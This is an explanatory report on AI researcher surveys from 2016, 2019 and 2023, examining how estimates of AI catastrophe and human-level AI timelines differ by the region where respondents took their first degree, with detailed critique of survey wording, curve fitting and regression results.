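# Regional and national differences in AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe

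## What the surveys ask and how they assign researchers to regions

In October 2023, AI researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. The median was 5% among researchers with first degrees from North America or Europe. This gap is hard to interpret because the question covers more than extinction, and modest changes in its wording change the answers. The place of a first degree is also only a rough guide to a person's background, since someone with a Chinese degree may have lived in the United States for twenty years.

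The figures come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. It reports on a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. For the 2023 round, the group wrote to every author it could reach who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 (15%) replied. The 2022 round drew on two of the conferences and had 738 respondents, and a 2016 round used nearly the same questions. Results from a 2024 round were not yet out when the survey's lead researcher wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method.

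### Questions about catastrophe

A person's catastrophe estimate is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. The 2023 survey measured it in two ways.

The extinction question came in three versions, and each respondent saw one, chosen at random. About half saw the open-ended version and gave the probability that further progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. About a quarter saw the loss-of-control version, which specified the same outcome but with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. About a quarter saw the 100-year version, which added a time limit to the open-ended one.

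The other question, about long-run outcomes, went to everyone. Respondents had to assume that machines will eventually be able to outdo human workers at every task, then split 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The answers for all regions combined were as follows.

| Question (2023) | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
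|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction question, open-ended | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction question, loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction question, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Long-run outcome question, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. A median of 5% therefore shows little about how widely the answers varied. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported a standard deviation of 23 percentage points for the open-ended version, which is larger than the mean.

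The group asked about extinction through loss of control gave a higher median than the group asked about extinction from AI advances in general. This is odd, because the first outcome is one case of the second and cannot be more probable. The same thing happened in 2022, with medians of 10% and 5% in much smaller groups of 162 and 149 people. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. The change of wording moved the median by five percentage points, the same as the difference between the Asian and North American medians. Wording does not explain the regional gap, because the versions went out at random and should have reached each region in similar proportions. But its effect suggests that the difference between 5% and 10% is not large. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in a group's views can move its median from one round number to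 the next.

It is also unclear what outcome the respondents had in mind. Grace and her co-authors added "disempowerment" to cover scenarios that would amount to the end of humanity even if some people survived. AI Impacts concedes that, as a result, nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments.

The long-run outcome question had respondents divide a fixed total among five outcomes. The mean answers, on the results page for AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), were 23% for extremely good, 29% for on balance good, 21% for neutral, 18% for on balance bad and 9% for extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad" matches the open-ended extinction median, which Grace and colleagues take as a hint that most of the "extremely bad" share stands for extinction or disempowerment. The means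 fit that reading less well, since the same people gave mean answers of 14% to 19% to the extinction questions. The 9% is probably lower partly because dividing a fixed total among five outcomes holds each share down.

### Questions about timing

Regional comparisons deal with timing more often than with catastrophe. The main date respondents estimate is the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury. They were also asked to judge feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

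A separate group of respondents answered questions about full automation of labor, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 2023 respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2047 but a 50% chance of full automation of labor at 2116, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The automation group first had to estimate when four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and was not told to assume undisrupted science. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggested that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". A regional timeline gap for HLMI therefore may not hold for full automation of labor, so comparisons between regions need to use the same measure.

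The answers also depend on how the question is framed. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half were given fixed periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and asked for the chance of HLMI within each. The group's forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years with fixed probabilities and after 34 with fixed years. Nobody knows which framing gives the better forecast, so the survey team gives them equal weight.

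In either version of the question, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. (These are the median answers to the fixed-probabilities version in 2023, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024).) The analysts then fit a smooth curve that starts at zero today, rises towards 100% and passes as close as possible to the three points. They use the gamma distribution, whose curves are set by two numbers, one for shape and one for scale. For this researcher, the best curve fits well, giving about 9%, 50% and 89% at the three dates. It also gives about 69% for year 30, although the researcher gave no estimate for that date.

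A second researcher's curve might stand at 30% in year 20 and 41% in year 30. The average of the two curves, which is the aggregate forecast, is then 40% in year 20 and 55% in year 30, so it crosses 50% between those years. For HLMI in 2023, the survey team averaged 1,714 curves in this way, and the result crossed 50% in 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls this date a median estimate, which is a common but slightly inaccurate shorthand. It is the date at which the average probability reaches 50%, and it may differ from the middle respondent's date.

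This procedure requires choosing which type of curve to fit to each respondent's answers and how to average the curves. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot always pass through three points, and Adamczewski found some bad misses. One respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Using more flexible curves barely changed the aggregate. The averaging method mattered more. When Adamczewski took the median of the curves instead of the mean, the aggregate began lower and later overtook the original. The mean is sensitive to a minority with extreme views in either direction. A region may therefore have a shorter aggregate timeline because its typical researcher expects HLMI sooner, or because more of its researchers expect it almost at once.

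### Timing, catastrophe and concern

Reports of these surveys sometimes conflate when respondents expect HLMI to arrive, how likely they think it is to end in catastrophe, and how concerned they are about AI. A region can rank high on one of these measures and low on another.

Between the last two published rounds, in 2022 and 2023, researchers as a group came to expect HLMI much sooner but did not come to think it more dangerous. The date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

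When researchers expect HLMI to arrive can still affect their estimates of catastrophe arithmetically, depending on the version of the question. Suppose that only HLMI could cause a catastrophe, and that the harm would follow soon after its arrival. The chance of catastrophe within 100 years is then the chance that HLMI arrives in that time multiplied by the chance that it turns out catastrophically. If two researchers both put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10%, but one is 90% sure that HLMI will arrive within the century and the other only 50% sure, their answers to the 100-year version are 9% and 5%. That difference equals most of the gap between the Asian and North American medians, even though the two researchers agree about how dangerous HLMI would be. The effect is weaker in the open-ended version, where a late arrival counts as much as an early one, and absent from the long-run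 outcome question, where everyone assumes that HLMI arrives.

In 2023, 1,345 respondents also rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, from none to extreme. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, compared with 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and 71% for worsening economic inequality. None of these three scenarios is human extinction. Grace and colleagues point out that a high rating could mean that a scenario would be especially bad or that it is especially likely, and the data cannot separate the two. Concern ratings therefore cannot be converted into estimates of catastrophe, and a survey that measured only concern would not show whether researchers in one country think catastrophe is more likely than those in another do.

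### Four ways to assign a region

To compare regions, an analyst must first assign each researcher to one. The analyst could use nationality, place of first degree, current residence, or employer.

A survey can assign researchers to regions by first degree, residence, employer's home country or nationality. Each can give a correct answer, but the choice can change which region a catastrophe estimate counts toward. For example, someone who took a first degree in Beijing and now works in the California office of a London-based company counts as Asian by first degree, North American by residence and European by employer. Their nationality may be Chinese, Australian if they went to Beijing as a foreign student, or American if they have since naturalized.

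The best way to assign researchers to regions depends on what the analyst hopes to explain. If views of AI form early, through schooling and the surrounding culture, the place of a researcher's first degree is a reasonable choice. If views follow current news and politics, residence should work better. Commercial pressure would show up most clearly when researchers are grouped by employer. Nationality matters mainly for questions of loyalty and trust between states, and it can change without a change in a person's opinions.

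The AI Impacts surveys group researchers by the region where they took their first degree. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked, "In which region did you complete your undergraduate study?" The options were Asia, North America, South America, Africa, Oceania, Europe, "Other" and "Don't want to say". The form didn't list the countries in each region, so a graduate of a university in Istanbul had to decide whether that was Asia or Europe. Graduates of universities in China, India, Japan and Iran all fall under "Asia". The form had no question about nationality or country of residence, though the survey software logged each respondent's location. The 2023 questions were nearly identical, and the published comparisons for 2016 and 2023 also group respondents by where they took their undergraduate degree. In 2023 the organizers used internet addresses to work out respondents'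 countries so they could decide which forms of payment to offer them.

A survey that recruits within a single country does not need to ask a question to assign respondents to a region. They study or work in that country now, so the grouping is closer to current residence than to where they took their first degree. Comparing "Chinese" results from such a survey with "Asian" results from AI Impacts therefore compares people who stayed or came back with a group that includes many who may have left.

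The survey's own organizers have used regional categories inconsistently. To see who had failed to reply in 2023, they looked up public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents and made a best guess at each person's region. Grace and colleagues reported that "people in Asia" were 84% as likely to respond as the base rate, but AI Impacts later gave the same figure for people who did their undergraduate study in Asia. A researcher who did an undergraduate degree in Beijing and is now in California belongs only to the second group.

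## The 2016 survey: Asian graduates expected human-level AI 44 years sooner

The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, found a large regional gap in timelines. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reported that Asian graduates, meaning researchers who took their first degree in Asia, gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for North American graduates. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference.

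### Who answered, and how the team found their regions

The team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded in May and June 2016. The invitation didn't mention the subject, because people with strong views about the future of AI might have been more likely to reply. Each respondent received a random selection of the questions, which took about twelve minutes to answer. One respondent in ten received $250.

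Before sending out the survey, the team tested the questions in interviews, asking people after each answer what they thought the question meant. Katja Grace, the lead author, described these trials in a podcast interview with the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Some people had misunderstood questions much like those in earlier surveys, so the team reworded them. Even so, Grace thought the survey's respondents were probably "barely giving it any thought".

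The survey form in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* has no question about region, nationality or country of residence. The team later looked up each respondent's undergraduate institution on academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar. In the 2022 round, respondents picked their own region from a list. The 2016 analysis also has a separate category for the Middle East, so a graduate of a university in Tehran presumably counted as Middle Eastern in 2016 but could have chosen "Asia" in 2022.

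Grace and colleagues used each respondent's undergraduate institution as a proxy for country of origin. They noted that many of the Asian respondents now studied or worked outside Asia, but did not say how many.

### The 44-year gap

The HLMI comparison rests on 68 Asian, 64 North American and 58 European graduates, with another 21 from everywhere else. In calendar terms, the Asian group's aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2046 and the North American group's in 2090. (The 2023 aggregate for all regions, 2047, is almost the same as the Asian date from 2016.)

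China and the United States had the most respondents, and their graduates' forecasts reached a 50% chance of human-level AI after 28 and 76 years, respectively. This comparison largely repeats the regional one, because the 36 Chinese graduates make up more than half of the Asian group and the 53 American graduates more than four fifths of the North American group.

The Asian result doesn't seem to be only a Chinese result. If the other 32 Asian graduates, 20 of them from India, had held views like the Americans', the 50% date for all Asian graduates would have been well after the Chinese one. It was only two years later, so the other graduates' own 50% date can't have been far beyond year 30.

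Differences between fields were much smaller than this 44-year gap. Grace and colleagues compared their results with a 2017 survey in which the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked a wider range of specialists a nearly identical question. The median date was 2061 among Walsh's AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists, compared with 2057 among the machine-learning researchers in Grace's survey.

The direction of the regional gap is more certain than its exact size. Half of those who got the HLMI question gave probabilities for fixed dates, the last of which was 40 years away. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains that this should have been 50 years, but there was a typing error. The median answer for that last date, across all regions, was 30%, so for a typical respondent in this half, the 50% date comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the respondent's answers.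 The Asian date of 30 years is within the range of the questions, but the North American date of 74 years is far outside it, and a different type of curve could have put it much earlier or later. The extension doesn't affect the finding that the Asian aggregate was at 50% by year 30, when the North American one was still below that.

The gap also complicates the survey's main result, a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years. That forecast averages everyone who answered, so it would have come out earlier with more Asian graduates in the sample and later with more North Americans. Robert Wiblin raised this in the Wiblin and Harris interview. If researchers in one region mostly read the same things and reach the same view, asking another fifty of them adds little, and weighting each region by how many of its researchers happened to reply is arbitrary. Grace agreed that this was a problem and said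 the team had no good way to deal with it.

### Forecasts for particular jobs

A smaller group of respondents answered questions about occupations instead of HLMI, starting with four specific jobs and ending with full automation of labor. The table gives the number of years from 2016 until each region's aggregate forecast reached 50%. The last column is the North American figure divided by the Asian one.

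| Occupation | Europe | North America | Asia | North America minus Asia | North America ÷ Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 | 9.6 | 1.3 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 | 14.6 | 1.1 |
| Full automation of labor | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 | 64.4 | 1.6 |

Asian graduates gave an earlier date than North Americans for every job, as Grace and colleagues observe, but for truck drivers the difference was about five months, which is negligible in a forecast of this kind. Europeans expected machines to replace AI researchers 29 years earlier than Asians did and almost 44 years earlier than North Americans did, but they gave the latest dates of the three groups for truck drivers and surgeons. No fixed ranking of the regions fits all of these answers.

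The regions disagreed about some near-term milestones as well as distant ones. Asian graduates expected truck driving and retail sales to become automatable at about the same time. North Americans roughly agreed with them about truck driving but put retail sales twice as far off as Asians did. That is the widest proportional gap in the table, although the gap for HLMI is wider, at about 2.5 to 1.

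The more distant dates are not very reliable. Asian graduates' forecast for full automation of labor comes about five years before their forecast for AI researchers, which is impossible, because full automation includes AI research. One likely reason is small sample sizes. Most respondents got the HLMI question, so the regional groups behind this table must be smaller on the whole, though Grace and her co-authors don't give their sizes. Another likely reason is that the curves were extended far beyond the years respondents were asked about. The fixed-years version of these questions stopped at 50 years, by which time the median respondent, all regions together, gave AI researchers only a 10% chance of being automatable and full automation of labor only 3%, according to AI Impacts. For respondents who got that version, a date of 109 or 169 years depends more on the shape of the fitted curve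 than on their answers.

The puzzling gap between forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labor, which appeared again in 2023, was also larger than the regional gap. Asian graduates expected HLMI in 30 years and full automation of labor in 104, a difference of 74 years, while the regions differed by 44 years on HLMI.

### The regression

A simple comparison of regions could mislead if, say, the Asian graduates were mostly students and the North Americans mostly professors. Grace and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate how much each of several traits is associated with a forecast, holding the others fixed.

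For each respondent, they calculated the number of years until that person's fitted curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI, then took the natural logarithm of that number. Many forecasts of this kind are a few decades and some are several centuries, so on the original scale a few very large answers could determine the result. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of those answers. It also turns ratios into differences, so going from 20 years to 40 counts the same as going from 100 to 200.

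A robust linear regression then related these logarithms to the respondent's gender, citations, years since starting a PhD, question framing and undergraduate region. This method gives less weight to answers far from the general pattern. Asia was the baseline, so each other region's coefficient measures its difference from Asia.

The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient converts it to a ratio of years. North America's coefficient is 1.05, which means that a North American graduate gave about 2.9 times as many years as an Asian graduate with the same gender, citations, seniority and question framing. Europe's coefficient is 0.52, or about 1.7 times as many years. The ranges in the table below extend 1.96 published standard errors either side of each coefficient, converted to ratios in the same way.

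| Undergraduate region | Coefficient | Standard error | Years, as a multiple of Asia's | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1.05 | 0.21 | 2.9 | 1.9 to 4.3 |
| Europe | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Middle East | −0.23 | 0.37 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Other | −0.27 | 0.58 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 2.4 |

The two headline figures give a slightly smaller ratio of about 2.5 (74 divided by 30). This doesn't conflict with the regression, because the methods differ. The headline figures come from averaged curves, which are sensitive to extreme views, while the regression compares individuals' own dates, gives less weight to extreme ones and adjusts for other traits. The headline ratio is also well within the regression's range of 1.9 to 4.3. The survey gives good evidence that North American graduates expected a longer wait, but because that range is wide, it gives much weaker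 evidence on whether the wait was twice or four times as long.

The European result is easy to overlook because the paper's text and abstract focus on Asia and North America. European forecasts were about 1.7 times as long as Asian ones, and North American forecasts were longer than European ones by about the same factor. Whatever separates North Americans from Asians also seems to separate them from Europeans, so an explanation that treats "the West" as one bloc would not account for the gap between North Americans and Europeans.

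Graduates from the Middle East and from the remaining regions, shown in the last two rows, gave dates slightly earlier than the Asian ones, but statistically indistinguishable from them. Another possibility is that the forecasts that need explaining are the late ones from North America, and to a lesser degree Europe, rather than the early ones from Asia. This is only a suggestion, because the groups in the last two rows are very small and their ranges are very wide.

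Among the other variables in the regression, only question framing had a detectable effect. Respondents asked to give years for fixed probabilities forecast about 29% fewer years than those asked to give probabilities for fixed dates, a smaller effect than that of region. Gender, citations and seniority had no detectable effect, but only about one respondent in twenty was a woman, so the survey was unlikely to detect a difference between women and men unless it was very large.

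The regression makes it unlikely that the regional gap comes from Asian graduates being more junior or less cited, or from an uneven split of the two question versions. It omits respondents' answers about whether they worked in industry or academia, what they researched and how much they had previously thought about when HLMI would arrive, all of which could also matter. The most serious omission is current residence, without which the regression can't show whether early forecasts are associated with having studied in Asia or with working there.

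### No regional figures for catastrophe

These regional results all concern timing. The 2016 survey also asked about catastrophe in its question on long-run outcomes, and the median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. But Grace and colleagues report this result only for all respondents together, and so does the fuller results page from AI Impacts. The 2016 survey had no separate question about extinction.

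Neither the paper nor the results page shows whether answers to the survey's other questions about risk differed by region. Respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system pursuing a slightly wrong objective could do great damage, and 70% considered this at least a moderately important problem. Nearly half wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI.

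The full dataset may show more. In *Some survey results!* (June 2017), Grace described a spreadsheet of 344 columns and hoped to share all of it soon except details that could identify people. In the August 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Grace said it still wasn't public and that the team hadn't got to most of the interesting comparisons between questions. The published results therefore can't show whether the Asian graduates surveyed in 2016, who expected HLMI so much sooner, also thought it more dangerous. The pooled median of 5% could come from regional medians that were all 5%, or from some well above it and others well below.

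The survey's published milestone forecasts can't show which region forecast better, because they pool all regions. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that ten of the survey's narrow-task milestones had been reached by March 2023, where the experts had expected nine. That is a good record for the respondents as a whole.

### How the press told it

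The survey reached a very large audience for a technical paper. Wiblin and Harris mention that Altmetric, which tracks online discussion of research, ranked it the 16th most discussed paper of 2017. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* lists more than twenty outlets that covered it, including the BBC, Newsweek and New Scientist, and says that they commonly emphasized the difference between Asian and North American estimates. Tech Xplore, a science-news site, gave that difference particular attention.

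Journalists also often cited the 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which they usually described as low. The Daily Mail and the Finnish magazine Tekniikan Maailma treated it as fairly good news. Such coverage could put a regional gap in timelines beside a worldwide figure for catastrophe, and a reader could easily think the survey had found a regional gap in both.

Retellings could also change who the "Asians" were. The paper made this more likely, because its section on the finding is headed "Asians Expect HLMI 44 Years Before North Americans" and explains only in its last sentence that region means the location of a researcher's undergraduate institution. Grace's blog post was more precise, describing researchers "who studied in Asia". But in the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin described those who gave the earlier dates as machine-learning researchers "living in Asia", and Grace didn't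 correct him.

The slip affected the discussion that followed. Wiblin suggested that researchers in China might expect faster progress because they could see research spending rising around them. Grace wasn't confident of any explanation, but said AI might simply be going well in China. Both ideas depend on what people see where they work, so they apply much less readily to the Asian graduates who had moved abroad.

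## The 2019 survey: a timeline gap that depends on the model, and differences in trust

Three years after the first survey, a team that included two of its authors put similar questions to a newer group of machine-learning researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that Asian graduates again expected human-level AI sooner than North American graduates. The regression table in the supplement shows that this gap hardly changes when the analysis includes more variables, although the main text gives the impression that it disappears. The survey also asked about trust and about rivalry between the United States and China, and the differences between countries were much clearer on some of these questions.

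### Who answered, and a lower bar for human-level AI

The team wrote to all 2,652 authors who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS or ICML conferences, and 524 (20%) replied. Most answered in September and October 2019. A technical error left some questions off some people's forms, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020.

Of the 524 respondents, 296 gave usable forecasts. Of the rest, 214 skipped the forecasting questions, 12 gave inconsistent answers, such as a lower probability for a later date, and two typed unintelligible text. The regions seem to have lost similar shares of their respondents, which makes it less likely that losing more than two fifths of the sample distorted the regional comparison. Among people whose undergraduate region the team could find, graduates of Asian universities made up 39% of those who replied and 38% of those who gave a forecast for human-level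 AI.

As in 2016, the team looked up where respondents had taken their first degrees. Zhang and colleagues warn that this is an imperfect guide to nationality, and cite earlier research that found it wrong for up to 20% of people. They also recorded where respondents worked, which gives an idea of how many had moved. Although 39% had a first degree from Asia, only 12% worked there, so at least two thirds of those with Asian degrees must have worked elsewhere.

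The 2019 respondents forecast "human-level machine intelligence", which is easier to reach than HLMI. Machines have to outperform the median person paid to do the task in 2019 on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, rather than all of them, and they don't have to be cheaper.

The aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2060, compared with 2058 when the team reanalyzed the 2016 answers by the same method, even though a less demanding definition should bring the date forward. Researchers may have become more cautious since 2016, or they may have paid little attention to the exact definition. The team also went back to the 352 people who had answered in 2016 and gave them the original definition. Among the 49 whose answers it could match, the forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, which fits the explanation that researchers became more cautious. But a shift that large could be chance in so small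 a group, and Asian graduates were disproportionately missing from it.

The survey fixed one weakness of its predecessor. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates were asked about dates up to 50 years away, instead of 40. That range included the overall 50% date, which was 41 years away.

### The regional gap in the regressions

Zhang and colleagues drew a forecast curve for each region, based on 94 Asian, 73 European and 67 North American graduates. They did not report dates comparable to Grace and colleagues' 30 and 74 years. Their regional result comes from regressions on the same logarithmic scale as in 2016, but with North America as the baseline. A negative coefficient therefore means a shorter timeline than North Americans gave.

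The first model included only gender, years since the first degree and undergraduate region. According to the paper's main text, Asian graduates' timelines in this model were 49% shorter than North Americans'. The full model added citations, type of workplace, conference, familiarity with AI safety research, expectations about the long-run effect of human-level AI, and question framing. Zhang and colleagues write that in this model "only question framing significantly predicted timeline lengths". Readers would naturally take this to mean that the added variables explained the regional gap. The table shows the results from their supplement, with percentages and ranges calculated from the coefficients.

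| | Demographics only | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Asia: coefficient (standard error) | −0.472 (0.229) | −0.495 (0.230) |
| Asian timelines compared with North American | 38% shorter | 39% shorter |
| Approximate 95% range | 2% to 60% shorter | 4% to 61% shorter |
| Europe: coefficient (standard error) | −0.207 (0.273) | −0.160 (0.264) |
| Fixed-probabilities framing: coefficient (standard error) | not included | −0.570 (0.195) |
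| Respondents | 289 | 289 |

The gap was very slightly larger in the full model, with almost the same standard error and the same number of respondents. The supplement marks the Asian coefficient as significant at the 5% level in both models, so the statement that only framing mattered does not match the table.

Controlling for framing could hardly have removed the gap, because the survey assigned the two framings at random. Framing could explain the whole gap only if the share of Asian graduates who got the fixed-probabilities version were about 83 percentage points higher than the North American share (0.472 divided by 0.570). In groups of 94 and 67 people, random assignment typically produces a difference of about 8 points.

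Any of the other added variables could have explained the gap. For example, if Asian graduates had worked in industry more often and industry researchers had expected faster progress, the Asian coefficient would have shrunk when the model included workplace. It didn't shrink, so these variables do not seem to account for the gap.

The 49% figure is probably a mistake. It looks like the full model's coefficient, −0.495, read directly as a percentage. The first model's coefficient, −0.472, converts to a ratio of years of about 0.62, which means that Asian graduates gave about 38% fewer years than North Americans. The paper's 57% figure for the framing effect has the same problem and should be about 43%.

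The evidence for the gap from this survey alone is still fairly weak. If the regions did not really differ, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time in the first model and 3% in the full one. Zhang and colleagues add that none of their significant results would survive a Holm correction, and they ask anyone citing the results to mention this. The correction sets a stricter threshold when an analyst tests many variables, because some will look significant by luck. The full model has sixteen variables, including indicators for missing data, so its strongest result would need a p-value below about 0.3%, and that result, for question framing, has a p-value of about 0.4%.

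The framing effect is almost certainly real, however, since it also appeared in 2016 and 2023. Similarly, the regional gap was not simply one of sixteen guesses, because the 2016 survey had already found a large gap in the same direction. The 2019 result is reasonably good support for that earlier finding.

It is much less clear whether the gap had narrowed. North American timelines were about 1.6 times as long as Asian ones in 2019, compared with 2.9 times in the 2016 regression. But the approximate 95% ranges (1.0 to 2.5 and 1.9 to 4.3) overlap, and the two regressions used different definitions and control variables. European graduates' timelines again fell between those of the other two groups, but they were not statistically distinguishable from North Americans', so the 2019 survey gives little support to the clear difference found in 2016.

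The 2019 team had data on where respondents had studied and where they worked, so it could have tested whether early forecasts are associated with having studied in Asia or with working there, but none of its published timeline regressions includes place of work. Outsiders can't run the test because the team had promised respondents privacy and did not release the full individual data.

### Catastrophe and AI safety

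The survey repeated the question on long-run outcomes, and 373 people answered it, including some from the recontacted group. The median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, down from 5% in 2016, and the mean was 7%. Zhang and colleagues report these results only for all regions combined, as Grace and colleagues did.

The full model in the timeline regression included a score for how good or bad each researcher expected the long-run effect of human-level AI to be. This score had almost no relationship with timelines, so the Asian graduates' shorter timelines do not indicate how dangerous they thought human-level AI would be.

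The closest thing to a regional comparison of views on risk is a question about how much priority AI safety research should have. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the answers, along with the survey's other policy results. Overall, 68% of respondents wanted the field to have more priority than it had then. On a scale from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more), American graduates scored 0.09 higher and European graduates 0.13 higher than Asian graduates, in a regression with several controls. Both differences are smaller than their standard errors of about 0.2. These results rule out a very large regional difference but not one of half a point.

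This question is also only loosely related to catastrophe. The survey defined safety research broadly, as work to make AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, so a researcher might want much more of it just to reduce self-driving car crashes. American and Chinese graduates differed more in their familiarity with the field than in the priority they gave it. On a scale from 0 to 4, American graduates rated their familiarity at 2.48 and Chinese graduates rated theirs at 1.98.

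### Rivalry between the United States and China

The survey also asked how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage various issues carefully over the next ten years. Each respondent rated five issues, chosen at random from thirteen, on a scale from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). The table gives mean ratings for four of the issues by place of first degree. The groups are small, with 17 to 27 graduates of Chinese universities and 30 to 43 graduates of American universities rating each issue.

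| Issue | China | All Asia | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing risks from US-China competition over AI | 2.26 | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.59 |
| Preventing AI-assisted surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties | 2.10 | 2.39 | 2.50 | 2.81 |
| Making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values | 2.53 | 2.51 | 2.19 | 2.23 |
| Preventing critical AI failures, such as a long regional power outage | 2.58 | 2.65 | 2.57 | 2.50 |

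Chinese graduates gave US-China competition the highest rating, but the difference from American graduates was not statistically significant. Only 17 Chinese graduates rated this issue. The gap between Chinese and European graduates was about three times its standard error, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

The average for Asia hides the Chinese result. Of the 47 Asian graduates who rated the issue, the 17 with Chinese degrees averaged 2.26, so the other 30 must have averaged about 1.6, almost exactly the European figure. An analyst with only the regional averages would see nearly equal figures for Asia and the United States and conclude that there was no meaningful difference.

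Researchers as a whole rated this issue lowest of the thirteen, at 1.77, while a sample of the American public gave it 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the wording may partly explain the low rating, because a researcher who thinks the risks of competition are real could still rate the issue low if they doubt that careful management by companies and governments would help.

Two of the other issues are more closely related to catastrophe. Asian graduates rated safe and aligned AI about 0.3 points higher than American graduates did, a gap roughly twice the standard error. With thirteen issues and several groups to compare, a few gaps of that size would appear by chance. The ratings for critical failures were nearly the same everywhere.

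### Trust in companies, governments and militaries

Respondents from different countries differed most on a question about trust. They imagined an organization in a position to strongly shape advanced AI and rated how much they would trust it to act in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Each person rated five randomly chosen organizations.

| Organization | First degree in the United States | First degree in China |
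|---|---|---|
| Chinese technology companies | 0.46 | 1.29 |
| Western technology companies | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| Chinese government | 0.14 | 1.30 |
| US government | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Chinese military | 0.27 | 1.01 |
| US military | 0.92 | 0.56 |

The two groups disagreed mainly about Chinese institutions. American graduates had almost no trust in the Chinese government, while Chinese graduates trusted it slightly more than they trusted the US government. The two groups had nearly the same level of trust in the US government. Chinese graduates trusted the US military less than American graduates did, but that difference could easily be chance because the groups gave only 15 and 17 ratings.

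Chinese graduates trusted Western companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, more than the Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba. The gap was 0.27 points, smaller than the 0.70 among American graduates.

Other Asian graduates did not share the Chinese graduates' views. Without the Chinese graduates, the average Asian ratings are about 0.2 for the Chinese government and 0.5 for the three Chinese companies, both very close to the American graduates' ratings. The 2016 timeline gap, by contrast, seemed to extend to Asian graduates from outside China. Treating Asian graduates as one group may therefore be useful for comparing timelines but misleading for comparing trust.

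Many of these Chinese graduates no longer lived in China. The survey showed the questions about the two militaries only to people who did most of their research in the United States or China. People working in the United States gave 60 of the 66 ratings of the Chinese military, so at least ten of the 16 Chinese graduates who rated it must have been working there. Their answers can't be treated as the views of researchers in China.

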